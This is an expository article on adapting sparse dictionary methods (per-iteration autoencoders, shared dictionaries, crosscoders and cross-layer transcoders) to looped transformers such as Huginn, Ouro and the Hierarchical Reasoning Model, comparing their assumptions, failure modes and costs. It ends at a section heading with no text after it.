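# Sparse dictionaries and crosscoders for neural networks that apply one block many times

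## Models that reuse one block, and the sparse dictionaries used to read them

A looped transformer is a neural network that applies the same block of layers to its hidden state several times before it produces an output. A sparse autoencoder is a much simpler network, trained on another network's hidden states to rewrite each one as a sum of a few parts that a person might be able to interpret. Researchers developed sparse autoencoders mostly on ordinary transformers, where every layer has its own weights and acts once in each forward pass (one run from input to output). In a looped model, the same weights act many times on states that keep changing, and it isn't obvious that one list of parts can describe them all.

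### From a stack of layers to a loop

An ordinary transformer language model turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward network then works on each position separately. Writing h for the hidden states and l for the layer number, the stack computes

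h(l+1) = f_l(h(l)).

The subscript on f means that every layer has its own weights. A looped transformer drops it:

h(t+1) = f(h(t), x).

Here t counts iterations, f is the reused block, and x is the input as the model encodes it. Some designs use x only to set the starting state, so the update becomes h(t+1) = f(h(t)). Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) studied this version in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*. Reusing L layers R times gives it an effective depth of L × R. Papers also call models that reuse a block "depth-recurrent" and their iterations loops, recurrences or steps.

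Reusing a block adds depth without adding parameters. It can also make stored facts available later in the computation. If an ordinary transformer stores a fact only in its early layers, its later layers can't look it up, which hurts performance on questions that chain two facts together. Kohli and colleagues trained small models on an invented world of 2,000 entities and 200 relations, and kept 5% of the facts out of every chained training example. Neither a four-layer model run once nor an ordinary eight-layer model learned to chain those facts, but the same four layers run twice made real progress.

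Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, found that small models memorised about 2 bits per parameter with or without loops, so looping didn't increase how much they could store. But at the hardest level of a nested arithmetic task, three layers looped four times scored 92.2%, compared with 34.8% for twelve distinct layers and 11.0% for three layers run once. Both results are consistent with the block making the same stored knowledge available at every iteration, so the same feature could plausibly appear at several iterations.

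Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, treat each application of a physical layer as its own "virtual layer", which makes it easier to refer to individual states. A model with 48 layers applied four times has 192 virtual layers, numbered 48 × (loop) + (layer), with loops and layers both counted from zero. A standard activation recorder attached to a physical layer keeps only the state from the last iteration and gives no warning, so anyone collecting states to train a dictionary has to separate the iterations first.

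### Feeding the input back in

Many looped models use input injection, meaning that the input x enters at every iteration. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) motivates this design by comparison with gradient descent, which minimises a function of the data by starting from an arbitrary guess and repeating one simple operation to improve it. That operation has to use the data at every step, because if the data entered only through the starting guess, the outcome would depend on the start alone. With injection, a model can start from random numbers and still settle on an answer that depends on the question, a property called path independence.

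In *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared otherwise matched models trained with and without injection, each with 730 million parameters and 336 billion training tokens. In models that loop only their middle layers, injection raised the score on BBH-CoT, a set of reasoning tasks with worked examples in the prompt, by 6.63 points, but lowered the score on the mathematics benchmark MATH500 by 3.60 points. They attribute the gains to the state no longer having to carry everything in the prompt from one iteration to the next. This matters when looking for features that persist, because a property of the input may be present at every iteration because the model adds it again each time, even if the state has not retained it.

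### Huginn, Ouro and the Hierarchical Reasoning Model

Geiping and colleagues built Huginn-0125, a 3.5-billion-parameter language model. Two opening layers, the prelude, turn the tokens into an encoding e. A core of four layers then repeats, and two closing layers, the coda, turn the last state into a prediction. The core R updates the state by s(i) = R(e, s(i−1)), starting from a random s(0). Each iteration first concatenates the state with e, then uses a learned matrix to map the result back to the width of one state. With 32 iterations, the eight stored layers unroll to 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 virtual layers.

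Training used a random number of iterations for each batch, with a mean of 32 and a long tail above it, and backpropagated through only the last eight. The loss applied only to the coda's output, so training did not directly reward readable intermediate states.

Repeating a block doesn't guarantee that the extra iterations improve a model's predictions. In one failed training run, the network learned early on to ignore the incoming state, and its predictions were equally good with 1 or 32 iterations. In the successful run, later gains depended on repeating the block. Geiping and colleagues found that the model's single-iteration performance hardly improved between 180 billion and 800 billion training tokens. With one iteration, it solved essentially none of the grade-school mathematics problems in GSM8K, while with 32 it solved about 35% under strict marking.

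Ouro-2.6B, from Zhu and colleagues, has 48 layers that form a single block, which runs four times starting from the token embeddings. It has no prelude, coda or input injection. Its distinguishing feature is deep supervision, which means training the output at every iteration. After each loop, the same output layer predicts the next token, and the training loss is a weighted sum of the four prediction errors. The weights come from a small "exit gate" that estimates, for each token, the probability that the model should stop after each loop. Without a correction, the gate would drift towards always selecting the last loop, because the loop with the most weight also gets the most training, which improves its predictions and further increases its weight. Zhu and colleagues counter this by rewarding the gate for spreading its probabilities across the loops.

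Ouro can therefore predict the next token from the state at the end of any loop, though not always accurately. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the 2.6B model scored 51.6% after one loop, 67.6% after two, 73.6% after three and 74.6% after four.

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, or HRM, is a different sort of object. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, trained it to solve Sudoku puzzles, mazes and the grid puzzles of the ARC-AGI benchmark. It has 27 million parameters and takes in a whole grid at once, so a "token" is a cell. It keeps two states, a low-level one that changes often and a high-level one that changes rarely:

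z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H, x), several times in a row, then z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L), once.

A few such cycles make up a segment. At the end of each segment, the model reads an answer from z_H, and a learned rule determines whether it halts or runs another segment from where it left off. The injected input enters the low-level module directly and reaches the high-level module only through z_L. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) uses 512-dimensional states and a limit of 16 segments. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) describes each module as a four-layer transformer and gives pseudocode with two cycles of two low-level steps each. With these settings, one segment takes 24 layer applications and 16 segments take 384.

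HRM also uses deep supervision, with a loss at the end of every segment, but no gradient passes from one segment back into the one before. Training therefore never directly rewards an early segment for producing a state that later segments could use. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, explain that backpropagating each segment's loss through all earlier segments would make compute grow with the square of the number of segments, while stopping the gradient between segments keeps the growth linear. Within a segment, HRM differentiates only the final update of each state.

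| | Huginn-0125 | Ouro-2.6B | HRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reused weights | 4 core layers | all 48 layers | two 4-layer modules |
| Iterations | 32 on average in training | 4 | up to 16 segments |
| Virtual layers | 132 at 32 iterations | 192 | 384 at 16 segments |
| Width of the state | 5,280 | 2,048 | 512, for each of two states |
| Starting state | random | token embeddings | fixed random vectors |
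| Input injection | every iteration | none | every low-level update |
| Where the loss applies | after the coda | end of every loop | end of every segment |

Because the weights are the same in every iteration, a user can run more iterations than the model saw in training, but how well this works varies a lot. Huginn, trained on random iteration counts, improves from 36.1% on the sentence-completion test HellaSwag with 4 iterations to 65.2% with 32. An HRM trained with a limit of 8 segments keeps improving on Sudoku up to 16, though Wang and colleagues saw little gain on ARC-AGI. Ouro was trained mostly at a fixed four loops, after starting with eight proved unstable, and it gets worse beyond four. At eight loops, the base model loses only a couple of points on MMLU, but the version tuned for long reasoning falls from 76.4% to 39.3% on a set of olympiad problems. Kohli and colleagues saw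 similar damage from excess iterations in their small models and call it overthinking. A dictionary trained on Ouro's first four loops and applied at loop eight would therefore be used on states that the model handles badly.

### Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

None of these hidden states comes with labels. The standard working assumption in interpretability is that a network represents a feature (some property of the input or of its own computation) as a direction in the space of hidden states, and that the state is roughly a weighted sum of the directions for whatever features are present:

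h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …, with most of the weights a equal to zero.

If there were no more features than dimensions, each feature could have a direction at right angles to all the others. The superposition hypothesis holds that networks represent many more features than that by using directions that are only nearly at right angles. Projecting h onto d_j to read off feature j then returns a_j plus a little interference from every other active feature. In 2,048 dimensions, the width of Ouro's state, two random unit directions have a dot product of around 0.02. With 50 other features active at strength 1, the interference comes to about 0.16, which is tolerable. With 2,000 active, it would be about as large as the signal. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that few features are active at once. Superposition also explains why individual coordinates of h tend to be hard to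 interpret, since each is involved in a great many features.

Rodrigues and Kang suggest, as an open hypothesis, that looping makes the crowding worse, because one 512-number state in HRM has to hold the fixed layout of the puzzle, the constraints worked out so far and the evolving solution at every iteration. The argument would be weaker for Huginn, whose state is ten times wider.

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the directions from examples of h alone. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, set out the usual form. An encoder computes the activations of a large number of latents, the units of the dictionary, and a decoder rebuilds the state from them:

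z = ReLU(W_enc(h − b_pre) + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_pre

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_dec is a direction, so the reconstruction in the second line is a fixed centre b_pre plus a sum of these directions weighted by z. There are usually many more latents than dimensions. The largest autoencoder that Gao and colleagues trained had 16 million latents and was fitted to the states of GPT-4 over 40 billion tokens.

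Reconstruction alone wouldn't produce interpretable directions, because a dictionary that large can copy its input in endlessly many ways. Something has to force most latents to zero. The older method adds a penalty on the sum of the activations, the L1 norm, to the squared error:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

A larger λ gives a sparser code and a worse reconstruction. The penalty also pushes every active latent towards zero, including those that should be strongly active. Gao and colleagues instead keep the k largest latents and set the rest to zero, a method called TopK. This lets them drop the penalty and choose the number of active latents directly. At equal sparsity, TopK reconstructed better than the ReLU version, and its advantage grew with the size of the dictionary.

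Two routine choices in that work may not suit a looped model. Gao and colleagues rescaled every state to length 1 before training, which would erase differences in length if a looped model's states grow or shrink over the iterations. They also took their states from a layer late in the network (five sixths of the way through GPT-4) but before the end, hoping for a state rich in features and not yet specialised for predicting the next token. Ouro predicts the next token four times in a pass, so "before the end" could refer to four different places.

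### Judging a dictionary

How faithful a dictionary is comes down, in the first instance, to explained variance:

1 − (mean of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (mean of ‖h − average h‖²).

A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average state. Gao and colleagues report the same quantity as a normalised squared error, where lower is better. Either measure is uninformative without L0, the number of latents active per token, because a dictionary that can use more latents will nearly always reconstruct better. Comparisons between dictionaries are fair only at matched L0, and even then a wider dictionary has an advantage. An infinitely wide dictionary could give every possible state its own latent, and so reconstruct perfectly with an L0 of 1 while revealing nothing.

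Squared error also treats all parts of the state as equally important, which they aren't. So researchers swap the reconstruction into the running model in place of the real state and see how much worse its predictions get. The common way to report the result is "loss recovered", where the zero point is the model's loss when the state is all zeros:

(loss with zeros − loss with ĥ) / (loss with zeros − normal loss).

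Gao and colleagues object that this measure makes almost any dictionary look good, because erasing the state does so much damage that even a poor substitute scores well. Their 16-million-latent autoencoder recovered 98.2% of the loss on this scale, but comparing training compute gives a much more accurate picture. GPT-4 running on the autoencoder's reconstructions predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

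Loss recovered needs careful interpretation in a looped model because it should depend on the iteration at which the dictionary's reconstruction replaces the state. No further pass through the block can repair an error introduced at the last iteration. If the replacement happens early, every later iteration works on the altered state, and with input injection the block may rebuild from x what the dictionary lost. A high score could then reflect repair by later iterations more than the quality of the dictionary.

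Some latents die, meaning they stop activating during training. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not activated for 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, they saw up to 90% of a dictionary's latents die. They reduced this to 7% in their largest autoencoder by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct the remaining error. Dead latents waste capacity and make a dictionary's nominal size misleading, which matters when comparing one large dictionary with several small ones.

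None of the four measures establishes whether a latent's label is accurate. Gao and colleagues cite a latent that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An earlier automatic method gave a high score to the explanation that this latent fires on every "stop". The method mostly checked that the explanation covered the cases where the latent fired, and gave little weight to the cases where it did not.

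### Same weights, different states

One dictionary should arguably work for every iteration. The block has a single set of weights, so its first layer responds to the same directions at iteration 2 as at iteration 20, and a feature that the block uses repeatedly should probably keep its direction. In Huginn, the block doesn't even receive an iteration number. Geiping and colleagues tried supplying one and found that the resulting models couldn't run past their training depth.

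The block's weights are the same at every iteration, but the states it works on differ. Huginn's first iteration works on random noise, and its thirtieth on a nearly finished answer. Some features may appear only in later iterations. The average state may also shift, in which case a single centre b_pre would fit no iteration well. A feature could even change direction between iterations if the block reads it along one direction and writes it along another.

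Experiments on the attention cache give some indirect evidence. When a model generates text, it stores each earlier token's keys and values, the vectors that attention will need later. A looped model ordinarily stores a separate set for every iteration. Geiping and colleagues let Huginn keep only four sets per token, overwriting older ones, and saw no loss on a conversational benchmark. They argue that entries from different iterations "match" because the same matrices produce them.

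Zhu and colleagues got a more mixed result from the 1.4-billion-parameter Ouro. Keeping only the last loop's entries during generation barely changed its GSM8K score (78.85% against 78.92%), while keeping only the first loop's cut it to 18.73%. Sharing entries while the model processed the prompt lowered the score by more than 10 points. This could mean that the loops represent things differently, or only that the first loop hasn't yet computed what later tokens need. Averaging all four loops' entries gave a score of 78.73%, which is some evidence against wholly separate representations, because averaging vectors written in unrelated codes should make them unusable.

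None of this tests a dictionary directly. To decompose a looped model's states, one can train a separate autoencoder for each iteration, a single autoencoder on the pooled states of all iterations, or a crosscoder, which takes the states from all iterations as input at once and gives each latent a single activation per token. Rodrigues and Kang, who trained autoencoders on HRM's states, list "cross step dictionaries" among the things still to try.

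## Three ways to build a dictionary for a reused block

Per-iteration dictionaries, a shared dictionary and a cross-iteration crosscoder all use the same kinds of encoder and decoder. They differ in which parts have a separate copy for each iteration, and this determines much of what they can represent. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats these methods as versions of one scheme, in which a sparse code computed from some input is used to predict some target.

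### The equations

Take one place in the block, such as the end of its last layer, and let h(t) be a token's state there at iteration t, with t running from 1 to T. Write σ for whatever function keeps the code sparse, such as TopK. Per-iteration dictionaries are then T unconnected autoencoders:

z(t) = σ(W_enc(t) h(t) + b_enc(t))

ĥ(t) = W_dec(t) z(t) + b_dec(t)

Latent 7 at iteration 1 has no connection with latent 7 at iteration 2. A shared dictionary drops the iteration index from the weights and keeps it on the activations:

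z(t) = σ(W_enc h(t) + b_enc)

ĥ(t) = W_dec z(t) + b_dec

Each latent now has one decoder direction and T activations per token, which make up its time course.

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced crosscoders to read several layers of an ordinary transformer at once. With iterations in place of layers, their equations become

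z = σ(W_enc(1) h(1) + … + W_enc(T) h(T) + b_enc)

ĥ(t) = W_dec(t) z + b_dec(t)

Here the weights carry the index and the activations don't. Training minimises the squared error summed over iterations, plus a penalty

λ Σ_i z_i (‖d_i(1)‖ + … + ‖d_i(T)‖),

where d_i(t) is the decoder vector of latent i at iteration t. The lengths ‖d_i(1)‖ to ‖d_i(T)‖ form the latent's decoder norm profile, which researchers use to judge where in the network a latent is present.

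Lindsey and colleagues call this version acausal, because a latent that helps reconstruct an early layer may depend on a late one. In a looped model, an acausal latent cannot be computed until the last iteration has run. A causal crosscoder reads only from layers at or before the ones it reconstructs. Lindsey and colleagues tried a "weakly causal" form, in which each latent reads from a single layer and helps reconstruct that layer and all later ones.

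They read layers jointly for two reasons. Neighbouring layers can work almost in parallel, so a network may spread the computation of one feature over the neurons of both. Features also tend to stay in the hidden state for many layers, so separate autoencoders would learn them again at each layer. In their illustration, two features combine into a new one over a few layers. Per-layer autoencoders use 13 latents for this, while an ideal crosscoder uses three. Persistent features are as much of a problem in a loop. The argument about parallel layers seems weaker, at least for a single physical layer, because every iteration uses the same neurons, which write the same vector again if they get the same input.

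### Timing and direction

Suppose that on input x, feature i adds a_i(t, x) d_i(t) to the state at iteration t, where a_i is a strength and d_i a direction. Per-iteration dictionaries allow any strengths and any directions. A shared dictionary can represent the feature with one latent only if d_i(t) is the same at every iteration. A crosscoder can represent it with one latent only if

a_i(t, x) = g_i(x) × s_i(t),

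where g_i(x) is the latent's single activation on the token and s_i(t) is its decoder norm profile. Training fixes the profile, so it's the same for every token. A crosscoder latent therefore can't show a feature that starts early on one input and late on another, while a shared latent can. On the other hand, a crosscoder latent can follow a feature whose direction changes between iterations, which a shared latent can't do. This is reasoning from the equations and not a published result, since no one seems to have trained all three designs on the same looped model.

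Lindsey and colleagues contrast crosscoders with earlier work by Yun and colleagues, who fitted one dictionary to all the layers of a transformer. Yun and colleagues' method treats a feature as the same across layers if its direction stays the same, whereas a crosscoder treats it as the same if it activates on the same data points.

Either criterion can merge unrelated features into one latent. If the model uses one direction for different purposes early and late in the loop, a shared latent will cover both. If two distinct features always occur on the same tokens, say one that marks a question and one that marks its computed answer, a crosscoder can put them in one latent that seems to change direction halfway through the loop. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) point out in *fmxcoders* that the crosscoder's loss scores each layer separately, so nothing in it pushes a latent to represent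 the same feature at different layers. A change in a crosscoder latent's direction is therefore only weak evidence that one feature has rotated.

In a study of language change, *ChronoLens* (2026) compared one autoencoder trained on text from all periods with a crosscoder that had a separate decoder for each period. The crosscoder cut the unexplained variance from 7% to 4%, and its features were linguistically more valid. The parallel with a reused block is loose because historical periods aren't iterations, and the separate decoders also gave the crosscoder more weights to fit with.

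### Three features over four iterations

Consider an invented model with four iterations and three features. Feature A is present at constant strength throughout. Feature B starts at iteration 1 on easy inputs and at iteration 3 on hard ones, then stays. Feature C is present throughout but changes direction after iteration 2. The ideal number of latents for each feature is:

| Feature | Per-iteration dictionaries | Shared dictionary | Crosscoder |
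|---|---|---|---|
| A: constant | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| B: starts at 1 or 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| C: changes direction | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 12, plus matching | 4 | 4 |

Recovering the three features requires matching the 12 per-iteration latents. Matching latents whose decoder vectors point the same way works for A and B but splits C into two features. Matching latents that activate on the same tokens works for A and C but can fail for B. If half of the inputs with B are easy, B's latent at iteration 2 activates on only half of the tokens that activate its latent at iteration 3.

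Randomness in training adds to the problem. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, reports that often fewer than 50% of an autoencoder's features stay the same when only the random seed changes. Two separately trained dictionaries could therefore disagree about half of their latents even if the states at the two iterations were identical, and the disagreement would look like features appearing and disappearing between iterations. Starting all the dictionaries from the same weights might reduce the disagreement, but I know of no reason to expect it to go away, because the states differ and small differences early in training can grow.

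The shared dictionary gives A and B one latent each, but it gives C two. B's time course is (1, 1, 1, 1) on an easy input and (0, 0, 1, 1) on a hard one, which is accurate. C's two latents have time courses (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), which look like one feature fading after iteration 2 and an unrelated one emerging. However, the second latent starts exactly when the first stops, on the same tokens, which suggests that they belong together.

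The crosscoder represents C with one latent, whose decoder vectors keep the same length and turn between iterations 2 and 3. It needs two latents for B, and there are two ways to divide the work:

- **By difficulty.** One latent activates on easy inputs and writes at all four iterations. The other activates on hard inputs and writes at iterations 3 and 4. Its encoder can recognise hard inputs by reading B with a positive weight at iteration 3 and a negative weight at iteration 1.
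- **By time.** One latent activates on easy inputs and writes at iterations 1 and 2. The other activates on all inputs with B and writes at iterations 3 and 4.

Both reconstruct the states perfectly, but the division by time includes a latent that seems to fade after iteration 2, even though nothing in the model has faded.

The sparsity rule determines which division training favors. Suppose every strength and every decoder length is 1. Under the penalty above, an easy input then incurs a penalty of 4 whether one latent writes at four iterations or two latents write at two each. TopK limits the number of active latents, so it favors the division by difficulty, which uses one latent on an easy input instead of two. Lindsey and colleagues also discuss a penalty on the length of all of a latent's decoder vectors joined into one long vector. This also favors the division by difficulty, with a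 penalty of √4 = 2 compared with √2 + √2 ≈ 2.83. They chose the sum of lengths for their experiments because it makes losses comparable with those of per-layer autoencoders and is better at isolating features specific to a layer. In a looped model, that choice would leave the treatment of B undecided.

A weakly causal crosscoder can learn only the division by time. Its latent for iteration 3 reads only the state at iteration 3, where B looks the same on easy and hard inputs.

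The result is worse if the dictionary has room for only one B latent. When easy and hard inputs are equally common, the best single decoder norm profile in the least-squares sense has the proportions 1 : 1 : 1.62 : 1.62. This looks like a feature that is present from the start and strengthens at iteration 3, but B does not behave this way on any input. On hard inputs, the latent adds 0.45 of B to the reconstruction of iteration 1, where B should be zero. It still captures 87% of B's total squared strength, so the problem would be hard to detect from explained variance.

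The number of extra latents grows with the number of iterations. With 16 iterations, a feature that can start at any of them may need 16 crosscoder latents, and a feature that changes direction at every iteration may need 16 shared latents. Which design needs fewer latents depends on whether real features vary more in timing or in direction. Timing probably varies at least somewhat, since Ouro's exit gate estimates a separate stopping probability for each token.

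### Describing the computation instead of the state

A transcoder describes what a part of the network does, where an autoencoder describes what a state contains. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda proposed transcoders as wider, sparsely activating approximations of a feed-forward network. Writing u(t) for that network's input at iteration t and y(t) for its output,

z(t) = σ(W_enc u(t) + b_enc)

ŷ(t) = W_dec z(t) + b_dec,

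and training minimises ‖y(t) − ŷ(t)‖² plus a sparsity penalty.

In a looped transformer, the feed-forward network of a given physical layer computes y(t) = M(u(t)) with the same M at every iteration. A single transcoder is a natural choice because it has only one function to approximate. The shared weights don't guarantee that a single autoencoder trained on states will suit every iteration, because the states differ between iterations.

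A transcoder needs training inputs from all iterations, even though M is the same at each one. A sparse approximation can be accurate on the inputs it was trained on and poor elsewhere, so a transcoder trained only at iteration 1 might fail at iteration 4. A transcoder can also miss features that persist in the state. If feature A stays there for 16 iterations but the transcoder's feed-forward network neither reads nor writes it, no latent has to represent it. Finding out whether a feature persists therefore still requires a dictionary of states.

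One of Lindsey and colleagues' variants falls between the two. It reads the input to a feed-forward network and reconstructs both the input and the output, so the relative lengths of a latent's two decoder vectors show whether the feature is in the input, the output or both. Nobody seems to have applied this to a looped block, but it would suit one. The encoder could read h(t), and the decoders could reconstruct h(t) and h(t+1). Since the block computes the same function each time (apart from any injected input), one crosscoder could cover every pair of successive states. Each latent would have an activation at every iteration, and its two decoder vectors could still point in different directions.

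A cross-layer transcoder, or CLT, lets latents at one layer contribute to the outputs of later layers. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, define it by

a(l) = JumpReLU(W_enc(l) u(l))

ŷ(l) = W_dec(1→l) a(1) + … + W_dec(l→l) a(l),

where l is the layer and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. There is one encoder for each layer and one decoder for each pair of a source layer and a target layer at or after it. The loss adds the reconstruction errors of all layers to a sparsity penalty. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes causal crosscoders in general as a generalisation of transcoders, and the CLT is a strict example, since each latent reads from one layer and predicts only outputs that come after the point where it reads.

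For one physical layer of a looped model, the iterations take the place of the layers. The encoder could then be the same at every iteration, for the same reason as with a single transcoder. The decoders might also depend only on the lag, meaning the number of iterations between reading and writing:

ŷ(t) = V(0) a(t) + V(1) a(t−1) + … + V(t−1) a(1).

This lag-tied CLT is a proposal based on the weight sharing, and no published work seems to have trained one. Whether lag alone is enough depends on how the block responds to small changes. If a latent's output adds a small vector v to the state, the next pass through the block turns it into roughly Jv, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the block's output with respect to its input state. After k passes, v has been multiplied by k such matrices. If J is about the same at every iteration, their product depends only on k, and lag-tying is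 justified. But J depends on the state, so this holds best when the state has nearly stopped changing. It is least likely to hold in the first few iterations, where new features are most likely to appear.

M computes y(t) from u(t) alone, so in principle a good enough transcoder could reconstruct y(t) using only V(0), without the longer lags. A CLT is still attractive because it simplifies the account of how features cause one another, since a persistent feature doesn't have to reappear as a new latent at every step. However, *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows in a toy model that a CLT can rewrite a computation with several steps as a sum of one-step computations. In a looped model, a latent at iteration 1 might appear to produce an output at iteration 4 directly, which would hide the intermediate steps that looping was supposed to provide.

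### Training on states that settle down

The pooled states used to train a shared dictionary aren't independent examples, because states from successive iterations can be similar. According to *Looped Latent Attention* (2026), Huginn's attention keys and values converge towards a fixed point over 32 steps, changing less with each step. Some models have similar successive states by design. *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free* (2026) describes a version of the language model Qwen3 that repeats four of its layers eight times without retraining. Each repetition keeps seven eighths of the old state and adds one eighth of the block's output.

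Suppose a 32-iteration model settles after iteration 8, and the dictionary is trained on the states from every iteration. Then 24 of every 32 training states, or 75%, are near-duplicates of the final state. Because the loss is averaged over states, the dictionary will use most of its capacity on fine details of the settled state. A feature that exists only at iteration 2 appears in at most 1 state in 32, so leaving it out raises the loss only slightly. Using every iteration also reduces the variety of the text. A training set of 300 million states covers 300 million tokens at one state per token, but only about 9.4 million tokens if each contributes all 32. A feature that occurs once in a million tokens would then appear at about nine tokens instead of 300.

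Sampling one or two random iterations per token would restore the variety but leave the bias towards settled states. To reduce that bias, one could sample iterations 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, or weight each iteration's error by how far the state typically moves in that iteration. The weights should have a minimum above zero, because the final state produces the answer, and a dictionary that represents it poorly would be no use for explaining the output. Any weighting favours some iterations over others, so explained variance should be reported separately for each one. The number of active latents could also vary between iterations. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) chooses a CLT's active latents jointly across layers, and the same approach would let the dictionary use more latents for iterations that change the state a lot than for those that barely change it.

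If state vectors get longer over the iterations, the later ones dominate the squared error even without duplicates. Lindsey and colleagues normalised each layer's activations separately so that every layer contributed comparably to the loss. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) divides activations by a factor estimated from the first batches of training data. Dividing all states from one iteration by the same number doesn't change their directions, so a shared latent can still apply at every iteration. But it does change how a feature's activation varies over the iterations. If the average length doubles between iterations 1 and 4 while feature A contributes the same amount, A's normalised activation falls from 1 to 0.5, so A seems to fade. Multiplying the activations by the same factors afterwards corrects this.

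Subtracting each iteration's average state corrects for shifts in that average between iterations, and for four iterations at width 2,048 it requires storing only 8,192 extra numbers. It also removes anything all tokens share at that iteration, including any signal of how far the loop has run. Such a signal would still be in the averages.

Settled states don't bias per-iteration dictionaries in this way, because each dictionary trains on its own iteration. They also provide a control. Two dictionaries trained at different settled iterations have almost the same data, so any mismatch between their latents is mostly training noise. A mismatch between iterations 1 and 2 is evidence of a real difference only if it is clearly larger.

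For crosscoders, settled states make the encoder weights hard to interpret. If h(31) and h(32) are nearly equal, then W_enc(31) h(31) + W_enc(32) h(32) is nearly (W_enc(31) + W_enc(32)) h(32), so the data determine the sum of the two matrices but not how it divides between them. The decoders don't have this ambiguity, because each has to reconstruct its own state.

### Runs of different lengths

A crosscoder has one encoder and one decoder for each iteration, so it needs a fixed number of iterations. Ouro normally runs four, but a token that its exit gate stops after two has no states for iterations 3 and 4. Huginn's user chooses the number of iterations, and Wang and Reid used 16. Since Huginn's core receives no iteration number, the first 16 states of a longer run match those of a 16-iteration run from the same starting noise. A crosscoder built for 16 iterations can therefore take the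 first 16 states of a 32-iteration run as input. If a run stops at 16, a crosscoder built for 32 needs some way to fill in the missing states.

Running every iteration while collecting states avoids gaps, but the dictionary then describes states the model wouldn't compute in normal use. Filling the gaps with zeros removes terms from the encoder's sum, which may leave latents too weak to activate. Filling them with copies of the last state is misleading unless the state has settled.

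Demou and colleagues randomly replace a layer's activations with zeros at the crosscoder's input and still train it to reconstruct every layer. They did this with ordinary transformers to make latents depend on more than one layer, but the same method might help a crosscoder handle missing iterations. For early exit, masking the last few iterations together would make more sense than masking each one independently.

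A weakly causal crosscoder avoids the problem at the encoder, because each latent reads only one iteration and can be computed before later ones run. Shared dictionaries and shared transcoders can be applied to runs of any length. They may be inaccurate beyond the iterations they were trained on, but one can measure the error. Per-iteration dictionaries also work when a run exits early, but there is no dictionary for an iteration outside the training range.

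### Counting the weights

Take a state of width 2,048, the width of Ouro's, and a dictionary of 32,768 latents, or 16 for every dimension. One encoder or decoder matrix then holds 2,048 × 32,768 ≈ 67.1 million weights. Ignoring biases, the designs need the following numbers of weights at one site in the block:

| Design | Matrices | 4 iterations | 16 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared dictionary or transcoder | 2 | 134.2 million | 134.2 million |
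| Lag-tied CLT | T + 1 | 335.5 million | 1.14 billion |
| Per-iteration dictionaries | 2T | 536.9 million | 2.15 billion |
| Crosscoder | 2T | 536.9 million | 2.15 billion |
| CLT | T(T + 3)/2 | 939.5 million | 10.2 billion |

The CLT formula comes from Barez and colleagues, with iterations in place of layers. The CLT has T encoders and T(T + 1)/2 decoders, so its total size grows roughly with the square of T. Going from 4 to 16 iterations makes the CLT nearly 11 times larger but doesn't change the size of the shared dictionary.

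Even the 16-iteration CLT is feasible to train. Draye and colleagues trained one on the 16 layers of Llama-3.2-1B, which also has width 2,048, with 65,536 latents per layer. By the same formula, it has about 20.4 billion weights, and training it on 300 million tokens took 17 hours on eight H100 processors. A CLT that treats each of Ouro-2.6B's 192 virtual layers as a separate layer would be far less practical. With 32,768 latents per layer, it would need about 1.26 trillion weights, compared with 2.6 billion in the model itself.

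The shared dictionary saves memory but not necessarily computation. For each token, it encodes and decodes T states, which takes as many multiplications as T separate dictionaries of the same width. Lindsey and colleagues point out that training a crosscoder likewise takes as much compute as training per-layer autoencoders that each have the same number of latents as the crosscoder. Sampling fewer iterations per token reduces the computation for a shared dictionary, but an acausal crosscoder normally needs all of them.

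The comparison also depends on whether the total number of latents is held fixed. The four per-iteration dictionaries in the table have 131,072 latents in total. If they had to split 32,768 instead, each would get 8,192, and together they would need the same 134.2 million weights as the shared dictionary. Each would then have to use some of its 8,192 latents to learn the same persistent features as the other three.

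A shared dictionary may need extra latents for features like C. If every feature used two directions, a dictionary of 65,536 latents could hold as many features as before. It would need 268.4 million weights, half as many as the crosscoder at four iterations and an eighth as many at 16. The saving would disappear only if features typically used as many directions as there are iterations.

Intermediate designs are also possible. Demou and colleagues replace a crosscoder's separate matrices with a low-rank factorisation, which builds each latent's weights at every layer from a common set of components. One could apply the same factorisation to per-iteration dictionaries, so that latent 7, for example, had related decoder vectors at iterations 1 and 2 but separate activations. Such a dictionary could in principle represent A, B and C with one latent each, if the common components could express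 C's change of direction.

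## Experiments with one dictionary shared across the layers of ordinary transformers

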